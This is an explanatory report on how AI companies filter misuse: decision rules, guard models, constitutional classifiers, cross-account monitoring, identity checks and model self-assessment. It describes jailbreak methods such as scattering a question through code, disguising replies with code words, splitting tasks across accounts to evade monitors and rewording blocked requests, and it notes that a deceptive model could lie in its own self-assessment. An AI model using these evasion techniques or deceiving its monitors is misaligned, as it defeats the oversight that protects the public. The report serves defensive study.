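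Two people can accept the same estimate of p and still disagree by a factor of a million about how many unanswered biology questions are as bad as one death. The rule needs only a rough ratio, which helps with burglary or credit card fraud. For a catastrophe, though, H is a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss, and there is little data on either, so whoever picks H effectively picks the answer. A large enough H would justify blocking all of biology, much as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, although b can also be very large if the person blocked is developing a vaccine.

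A company can ban some requests outright instead of putting a number on the harm they could do. Anthropic (2026) told a member of its programme for verified security professionals by email that requests to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, stay blocked whatever the user's status. A ban like this treats H as infinite and ignores p. It does little harm when hardly any innocent people need the answer, but it suits the lock question poorly because honest people ask it all the time.

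### Guards that argue both readings

Most guards give a verdict without setting out the alternatives. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained a guard called ARBITER to argue both sides before it decides. It works in four steps:

1. It writes a short argument for the most plausible innocent reading of the request, using up to 24 tokens.
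2. It writes a separate argument, of the same maximum length, for the most plausible harmful reading.
3. It compares the two in up to 40 tokens.
4. It names the winning reading and labels the request safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, it also quotes the words in the request that it relied on.

For the lock question, someone might argue that the intent is innocent because people often lose their keys, or that it is harmful because the writer never says whose house it is.

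ARBITER is based on Llama 3.1 8B, which generated the arguments for its own training data without seeing the correct labels. Islam and colleagues then trained the model to produce these arguments followed by the correct label. Standard training weights every token equally, so the single word "unsafe" has very little effect compared with nearly 90 tokens of argument. They instead averaged the error separately for each part of the output and gave the label ten times as much weight as the arguments.

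This new weighting in training mattered more than arguing both readings. The researchers trained guards on each of three datasets and tested each guard on all three. Averaged over the nine results, the new weighting raised the F1 score of guards that argue both readings by about 6.5 points. With the same weighting, arguing both readings scored only about one point higher than ordinary reasoning. ARBITER also scored about 1.5 points higher than a guard with standard training and no reasoning, but it took 0.66 seconds per request, against 0.07 for a non-reasoning guard.

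ARBITER's written arguments also do not always show why it reached its verdict. Two people read its reasoning on 200 requests and found that the comparison in step 3 did not support the final label in about 15% of them. This may be because the training method attached the correct label to each practice argument, even when the argument supported the opposite label.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LR-Guard, a faster version of the method that compares the same two readings without writing them out. It adds 32 special tokens to the end of the request: 8 for the innocent reading, 8 for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. Training pushes the model's activations at these tokens toward those ARBITER has while writing the corresponding text. The model can process all 32 tokens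 at once, but it would have to write out an argument one token at a time. Handling one request at a time, ARBITER took 9.8 seconds per request and LR-Guard took 0.5, a 19.4-fold speedup.

LR-Guard can write out its reasoning afterwards if asked. A reader judged that the reconstruction kept the meaning of all three parts of ARBITER's reasoning in 72 of 100 cases. The hidden tokens seem to affect the verdict. When Islam and colleagues replaced the activations at those tokens with ones from a request with the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the correct answer.

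The table gives false positive rates for the versions of both guards trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and unsafe requests.

| Harmless requests from | ARBITER | LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (alarming words) | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreak tactics) | 7.62% | 9.05% |
| ToxicChat (real conversations with a chatbot) | 5.19% | 5.34% |
| AEGIS2.0 (a general safety dataset) | 38.45% | 40.11% |

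The guards caught between 95% and 97% of the harmful requests in XSTest and WildJailbreak, so their low false-positive rates there did not come from passing everything. The two guards differ by only two or three prompts on these sets. The WildJailbreak result may overstate how well the guards perform, because many of the same researchers created WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and the prompts may be similar.

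The high rates on AEGIS2.0 show how much the training data matters. A version of ARBITER trained on AEGIS2.0 examples flagged 13.48% of the dataset's harmless requests. The datasets probably use different standards for labeling requests harmful, and a guard can't infer those standards by reasoning about what a user meant.

This method also departs from the decision rule. ARBITER picks the reading that the request supports better, which amounts to blocking when p is above 50%. Under the rule, that is correct only if H equals b. If an answer could do 1,000 times as much harm as good, the filter should block even when the odds of the harmful reading are only 1 to 1,000. The training labels may partly correct for this, since people who label data are probably stricter about weapons than about insults. A builder could also use the probability that the guard gives to "unsafe" instead of its final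 choice, and set a lower threshold for worse harms. To check such a threshold, the builder would need many thousands of labelled requests, because the check requires distinguishing a risk of 1 in 500 from a risk of 1 in 2,000.

### Intent that shows only across many requests

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and to be testing their clients'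 defences.

Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, send much the same requests and truthfully make the same claim. The group also mostly used standard open-source testing tools. For any single request, p was therefore low, and H was low too, because one network scan does little damage.

The sustained activity eventually exposed the group. Anthropic reports that, at the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. But by then the group had already launched its campaign.

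The decision rule helps explain why a long series of requests can reveal intent that a single request can't. Suppose that an attacker is only 1.2 times as likely as an honest tester to send each request, and that 1 in 10,000 users is an attacker. After one request, p is still about 1 in 8,300. If the requests were independent, 50 of them would multiply the odds by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, and raise p to nearly 50%. If the attacker spread the same 50 requests evenly over ten accounts, p for each account would be only about 1 in 4,000.

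Real requests are far from independent. An honest tester who sends one network scan will probably send 49 more, so the true increase is much smaller than 9,100-fold. Behaviour that is rare among honest testers, such as attacking 30 unrelated organisations at once, would be better evidence. H also has to cover the whole project, since 50 steps that together complete a break-in do far more harm than 50 unrelated scans.

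Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several more cases in which the user's intent was hard to tell from any single request. A group in Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session showed the full purpose. The group went on to test-fire a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and the group asked Claude why within hours.

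In another case, a purchasing manager in Moscow asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which Anthropic describes as individually mundane. The same person also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Because the manager revealed the intent in different requests from the ones that needed judging, a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't connect the two.

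In a third operation, which used role-play, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, though about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. In two weeks, the personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay for more messages once they used up an allowance. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Even a filter that judged the content of each reply perfectly would have passed these conversations, because the harm lay in the app's false claim to customers that all the profiles were human.

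These cases show that such misuse happens, but not how common it is. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and it can only describe what it caught. It also cites such misuse to justify keeping customers' data, so it has an interest in the conclusion. However, a broader sample supports the same conclusion. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse over a year, and found that technical skill no longer separated high-risk users from low-risk ones. They differed in orchestration, meaning how they organised AI to carry out an operation.

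A monitor that searches the summaries of one account at a time will miss a task divided among several accounts. It has to group the sessions that seem to come from one person or project, then assess what the combined work would let someone do. Grouping is the hard part, because groups that are too narrow contain only fragments of the task, while groups that are too broad may combine innocent requests from people who merely share an office network.

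A builder can also test a monitor with the policy that forbids complete pancake recipes. Testers split the recipe over several messages, sessions and accounts, with unrelated requests in between, and record when the monitor stops detecting it. The builder also needs a comparison group of people who ask about batter one week and frying pans the next for ordinary reasons. Without that group, a monitor that flags everyone who asks about breakfast would score well.

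Even a perfect monitor covers only one company's traffic. The dating apps used models from several providers for different jobs. Anthropic also found a platform for life scientists that sent biology requests to more permissive models when it expected Claude to refuse them. Companies can share findings after an investigation, as Anthropic did with other AI developers in the dating case, but this is much slower than filtering.

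### Monitoring without keeping customers' data

A monitor that compares sessions over several weeks needs records of them. Many businesses had zero-data-retention arrangements, under which Anthropic analysed their conversations and then discarded them. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period with Fable 5, and customers in regulated industries objected.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords, and send any flags to the customer. No one at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that the system entered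 public beta in November 2026.

The arrangement works best when the customer is honest and the problem is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key. A bank knows whether it has hired someone to test its network, so its own staff can settle questions of intent that Anthropic could only guess at. But security teams must now staff the queue of alerts themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

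The system is less suitable when the customer itself is the problem. The platform for life scientists had used a service with zero data retention to hide its users' requests, and a business like that would have no reason to act on a flag. Attacks spread across several customers may also be harder to detect if each customer holds its own records. How well the system handles either case will depend on which businesses Anthropic accepts and what its automated systems can compare.

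OpenAI is trying a similar approach. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic's retention policy still applies to non-enterprise users of its strongest models, so individual subscribers get less privacy than enterprise customers.

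### Checking who the user is

A company can also reduce the uncertainty by finding out who is asking. Anyone can claim to be a penetration tester, but proving it takes more effort, so a checked claim should lower p much more than an unchecked one. Anthropic draws this conclusion for biology in its September report, which describes researchers who redesigned toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. Its classifier largely let them through by design. Anthropic doesn't assert that they meant harm, but argues that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

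Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already does this for security work. Anthropic advises that people don't need the programme to review code or fix known flaws, but may need it for authorised penetration tests or to check that an exploit works. Applicants have to identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work, and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic offers independent researchers only one of the three levels of access, called Defense. OpenAI has a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it was expanding to thousands of verified people in April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

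Suppose verification lowers the share of users who mean harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. Under the decision rule, the filter can then answer requests for which H is up to about 1,000,000 times b, instead of about 10,000 times b. But if criminals control 1 in 100,000 verified accounts, p can't fall below that level, and the limit is about 100,000 times b.

Attackers can get around verification by using stolen accounts. In one case in the September report, a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys (the passwords that let software use a model) stolen from other customers. A genuine professional record doesn't guarantee good intent either. Another attacker claimed to have earned rewards for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they were extorting. Verification therefore works better alongside monitoring than as a replacement for it.

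The privacy objection to verifying users' identities is stronger when the company also knows what they asked. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects Anthropic to have difficulty defending its privacy promises, and some users to leave rather than prove who they are for simple searches. A journalist investigating a weapons programme may have good reasons not to link their passport to their questions. The objection is weaker if the company asks for identification only when someone wants help with the riskiest work, but anonymous users still get a worse service.

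The programme's rules show the same conflict. In April 2026, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. By July, Anthropic let them apply if they set up a separate workspace that kept data. Organisations with the strictest confidentiality duties, which often have serious security teams, therefore had to give up some privacy to get fewer false positives.

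Verification also takes time, and approval doesn't prevent all false positives. Anthropic warns members by email that the filter may still block work their approval covers. They can then submit a form to have a team review that particular block. That review is little use to investigators like Hugging Face's, who needed answers during an attack. A security team that expects to rely on such a programme should apply well before an attack.

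## Combining the signals in a deployed system

Identity checks and account monitoring help establish who is asking, but a company still needs a filter that judges each exchange while the model writes its reply. The best-documented example is Anthropic's series of constitutional classifiers, which guard its models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published results for two generations and for two designs in between, so readers can see what each change achieved.

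### The first generation

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what a model may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic turned such rules into a filter in three steps:

1. It wrote rules about what the model may help with as well as what it may not.
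2. A language model generated synthetic training examples from the rules.
3. Anthropic trained two classifiers on these examples. One read the user's request, and the other read the reply as the model produced it.

A builder who works this way doesn't need a large collection of real weapons requests, which would be scarce and risky to keep. The filter is also easy to change. For example, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it.

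In Anthropic's tests of the first generation, published in 2025, the classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject, and participants found one. Universal jailbreaks matter most because someone building a weapon needs many answers.

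### Two ways around it

Later testing found two kinds of attack that got past these classifiers. Both worked because one classifier read only the request and the other only the reply. Suppose a filter's policy forbids pancake recipes. In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a question about pancakes into pieces that are unrecognizable on their own, scatters them through a long harmless text, such as a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble and answer the question.

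In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its reply, for example by calling flour "snow" and eggs "moons". A classifier that reads only the reply receives an odd passage about stirring moons into snow. In Anthropic's tests, attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings.

These disguises make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the second generation, reports that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. Under two attacks that scattered the question and disguised the reply, it scored 49% and 32.3%. The questions have four options, so 32.3% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But an attacker can choose the less damaging disguise, and Anthropic expects attackers to find others that reduce the model's capability even less.

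### Judging the reply with its request

Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier. It first evaluates the request alone, then, as the model writes, checks each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. Because the classifier has the request as context, it can recognize that "snow" means flour.

Anthropic ran its usual request classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on whole exchanges instead of training a new classifier. It then had people attack this exchange classifier and the first-generation design, looking for one strategy that would produce detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Anthropic counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with answers that met at least half as many grading criteria as those of a model without safeguards. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities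 in 695,000 attempts on the first-generation design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier.

The added context may not explain all of this improvement, because the exchange classifier also used a more capable model to check the replies. The older design had used a model smaller than Haiku for that task. The change in model made the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

Some of the classifier's success also comes from detecting attack form, even though its rules concern harm. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a scattered question often becomes detectable once the model begins to reply, because the reassembled text tends to resemble the ciphers that Anthropic had trained the classifier to block. In those cases the classifier can recognise the suspicious format without working out what the answer would enable. How much this contributes is unknown, but a builder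 could find out by having the model give harmless answers in the same formats and counting how many are blocked.

Using form in this way is reasonable for weapons, where the decision rule justifies blocking a request even when bad intent is unlikely. It also affects few innocent users, because they rarely want chemistry answers in cipher.

### Two stages instead of one

To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, an arrangement called a cascade. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% to the larger one, which decides whether to block them.

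If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the smaller one uses a third of that, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 10% × 1 = 0.43 units, because the larger classifier runs on only 10% of exchanges. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of the total because it runs on all of them. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A more efficient version of the larger classifier accounts for a factor of 3, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

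The first stage of a cascade can flag 10% of exchanges because a wrong flag only leads to a second check, whereas a filter that refused that many would be useless. But the second stage never examines an attack that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its own collections.

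OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage is a fast classifier that checks whether content is about biology. *Constitutional Classifiers++* contrasts this with Anthropic's first stage, which targets jailbreak attempts. A topic classifier doesn't need to recognise new jailbreak techniques, and escalating harmless content, such as biology homework, does little damage if the second stage is accurate. However, it fails when an attacker hides the topic. Anthropic's first stage probably reacts to both harm and attack form, since Anthropic trained both stages from rules about harm.

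### A probe on all traffic

The second generation, published in January 2026, replaces the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the protected model. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on one mid-sized open model. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

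The probe gives a score after every token, so one odd word could produce a high score and stop a harmless reply halfway through. Anthropic reduced this risk by averaging the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training.

Anthropic also changed how the probe learns from its examples. Each training exchange has a single label, even if only the end is harmful. Suppose two replies open with the same 50 words about laying out equipment, and then one gives a pancake recipe and the other explains how to make a weapon. Ordinary training would label the opening harmless in one example and harmful in the other, which would push the probe towards a 50% score on those words. Anthropic instead weighted each position by an amount that grows exponentially with the probe's score at that position. Low-scoring positions hardly count in training, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and give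 a high score only when harmful content appears. Confident false alarms in harmless exchanges count heavily.

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the probe's training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe that used every layer of the model, a lower rate than for the cascade's small classifier and slightly higher than for its large one. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which suggests that it relies more on topic.

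The probe and the large classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system calculates:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are log-odds, which are positive when harm is more likely than not. Suppose the system blocks anything above 0 and the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. If the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange. If the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25 and the exchange goes through. (These scores and the threshold are invented.)

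Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and 0.05% was ultimately refused. Escalating 5.5% takes 0.055 units of compute on the earlier scale, compared with 0.43 for the cascade with two classifiers, which matches the eightfold saving that the paper reports. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed for a model the size of Claude Opus 4.

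The final system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the first-generation design when Anthropic rebuilt it for comparison. Anthropic describes the drop as 87%, measured against the first generation's published figure of 0.38%. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, so the final system's clearest benefit is its low cost.

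Even an accurate filter protects only the traffic it runs on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not cover contractor chats. A detection rate measured only on filtered traffic would not reveal such a gap.

### How strong the evidence is

The vulnerability count for each system is small, so chance could have affected it greatly. The usual estimate of this uncertainty assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. The 95% interval for a count contains every average that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. For a count of 1, it runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing by the 198,000 attempts on the final system gives 0.01 to 2.8 vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts.

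| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

All four intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the systems really differ, so a direct comparison is more informative. Attackers found 14 vulnerabilities in the first-generation design and the final system together, and 22% of the attempts were on the final system. If the two were equally robust, the final system would have had one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the final system is more robust.

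Pooling the three systems that judge whole exchanges gives better evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first-generation design. If they were no more robust than that design, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. Judging the request and reply together therefore probably helps, but the data can't establish which of the three is the most robust.

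Even these calculations are optimistic, because the attempts were not independent. Someone who finds a promising trick may send hundreds of variations of it. The protected models also differed, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

The time attackers needed is also inconclusive. Four jailbreaks worked on all eight questions against the first-generation design, and they took an average of 27 hours. The only one to do so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours and did not work on all eight questions.

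No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that expert attackers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic reported in January that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. The cascade's results show that such a finding depends on who the attackers are and what tools they have.

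### Checking structure and meaning separately

Anthropic's classifiers learn from labelled examples, and nobody can fully separate the signals inside them. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, give the two signals separate checks. Their filter examines only the request, and one branch looks for a suspicious structure:

1. A language model extracts the content of the request into a structured outline.
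2. A second step rewrites the request using only that outline.
3. A third step compares the original with the outline and the rewritten version to see whether anything important has disappeared.

The other branch reads the original request and judges whether its meaning is harmful. A final step combines the two verdicts.

The structural check relies on the idea that a plain request survives this process, while a jailbreak that spreads its meaning over many fragments often does not. "Give me a pancake recipe in the voice of a pirate cook" is easy to outline. If the user splits the same request across a computer program to hide it, the outline may describe the program but omit the request. The rewriting step can't restore what the outline lacks, so the loss shows up in the comparison.

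With the open model Qwen2.5-72B as its checker, DoubtProbe cut the success rate of CodeAttack, which hides requests in code-like structures, from 15.2% to 0.1%. On JBB, a jailbreak benchmark, the success rate fell from 29.3% to 10.0%. The difference would make sense if JBB contains more attacks written as coherent prose. The structural check finds little in such attacks, so the filter must rely on its judgement of meaning.

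The false positive rate was 2.2% on ordinary instructions and 1.6% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. Neither rate covers harmless requests with a complicated structure. A pancake recipe hidden in a program should fail the structural check just as a dangerous question does, and a long contract or a real codebase might also lose details in the outline. The structural branch detects the form of an attack, although it can detect new templates.

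Yin and colleagues run the filter while the protected model writes its reply. The system holds the reply until the filter finishes, so the user waits only for the slower of the two. This doesn't reduce the total computing, and running a model with 72 billion parameters several times for every request takes a lot of computing. DoubtProbe would make more sense as the second stage of a cascade, where it would examine only a small share of the traffic.

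### The model assesses its own conversation

In October 2026, Anthropic described a check that uses the protected model itself (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

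This takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and still has the intermediate results in memory. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), an article about the method on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that it adds less than 2% to the computation. The user doesn't see the assessment, and it isn't added to the conversation.

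At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones. A stronger model with detailed instructions labeled the test conversations, so these figures measure agreement with that model. If that model missed a harmful conversation, a self-assessment that also missed it would count as correct. According to the Ifeng article, Anthropic also used a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to write the training examples, and Claude can inherit its blind spots.

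Some evidence suggests that Claude learned more than a list of forbidden subjects. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, the detection rate for the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. The detection rate also rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, at the same false positive rate.

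One objection to self-assessment is that a jailbreak may have already deceived the model making the assessment. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a separate moderation model understands less but is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. If a persona has convinced Claude that a request is innocent, Claude may still believe this when it assesses the request.

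In the BELLS tests, general models often answered requests that they classified as harmful when asked about them directly, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbreak can therefore stop a model from refusing a request without changing how it classifies that request, so asking the model afterwards whether the request was harmful may still detect the misuse. This is less likely to work when the attacker has supplied a convincing false purpose. Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as one additional layer of defence, and O'Shei expects companies to combine it with independent controls.

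The objection is most serious for a model that deceives on purpose. As the Ifeng article points out, a future model that hid its intentions in a reply could also lie in its self-assessment. Self-assessment is therefore better suited to catching misuse by users than misconduct by the model.

The Ifeng article reports that when Anthropic used self-assessment as a live filter to block replies immediately, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see which request was blocked and keep rewording it until it gets through. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background, groups the flags by organisation every night, and sends its safety team the accounts with several serious flags in a day.

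Grouping the flags also reduces false positives. If an innocent user has 20 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 1,000. A user with 20 harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of a flag, will almost certainly have at least three. The estimate for innocent users assumes that wrong flags are independent, but a virologist whose work resembles misuse will get them every day.

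Anthropic can adjust for some of these users. The Ifeng article describes the option of adding a note to the assessment instruction that says a customer has permission to look for flaws in a particular piece of software. Claude then allows work on that software but still flags attacks on other targets. This makes better use of a verified identity than exempting the whole account.

The system has found misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. In one investigation, it identified more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate a large scam. These cases show that the extra layer is useful, but we can't tell from them how much misuse it misses.

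### What to do with a flag

The right false positive rate depends on what happens after a flag. The table compares four responses, using figures from Anthropic's systems.

| Response | Effect of a wrong flag | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate to a second classifier | A little extra computing | About 5.5% of traffic |
| Refuse | The user gets no answer | 0.05% of traffic |
| Send to another model | The user gets a weaker answer | Under 5% of sessions, as expected at Fable 5's launch |
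| Queue for review | Some staff time and a loss of privacy | 1% of harmless conversations |

Only the last figure is a false positive rate, since the others include correct flags.

A filter that refuses requests has to be accurate because a mistaken refusal leaves an innocent user with no answer. Sending the request to a weaker model harms innocent users less, so the filter can flag more requests, though the complaints at Fable 5's launch show that people who lose the stronger model every time still object. Switching models prevents harm only if the weaker model is less useful to an attacker.

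Wrongly flagging a conversation for human review affects the user less than wrongly refusing a request, but reviewers can check only a limited number of flags. A 1% false positive rate across a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 wrong flags, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. This is why self-assessment includes a priority score and why Anthropic groups flags by organisation before anyone reads them.

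Like rapid response, a queue lets the first harmful answers through, so it suits fraud or harassment better than weapons. A single flag should rarely be enough to close an account.

A company can also block only the clearest cases and quietly record the borderline ones in a queue, because a queue gives attackers no immediate feedback.

A system can also combine attack form and consequence through its choice of response. An odd encoding is a good reason to send a request to a second classifier rather than refuse it outright, because the extra check does innocent users no harm. For example, a Base64-encoded request for a pancake recipe could trigger the first stage, go to a classifier that can decode it, and receive a normal answer. If the second classifier can't decode the request, the company should decide whether to refuse it based on how much harm the protected model could do by answering.

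### Anthropic's release pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", because these were not yet good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause delayed some launches.

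Amodei's essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and Johnson's article treats this delay and the release pause as the same thing. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) distinguishes them. Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January to improve its protection against theft and make its models behave more reliably. The release pause applies to existing models and has no announced end date. Anthropic had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and the quoted passage doesn't name the models Anthropic is holding back.

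The passage also does not make clear whether the classifiers miss too many attacks or block too many harmless requests. Either problem could justify a delay, since a company can usually reduce one by making the other worse. But Amodei refers to the standard that more capable models require, which suggests the problem is missed attacks.

A filter that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for a more dangerous one. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests, and a new model's answers to the rest would do ten times as much damage as the old model's. To keep the expected harm at its former level, the filter has to miss only a tenth as many, which means catching 99.5%. If the builder achieves this only by lowering the threshold, the false positive rate will also rise. To avoid that, the builder has to make the filter better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which can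 take longer than a launch schedule allows.
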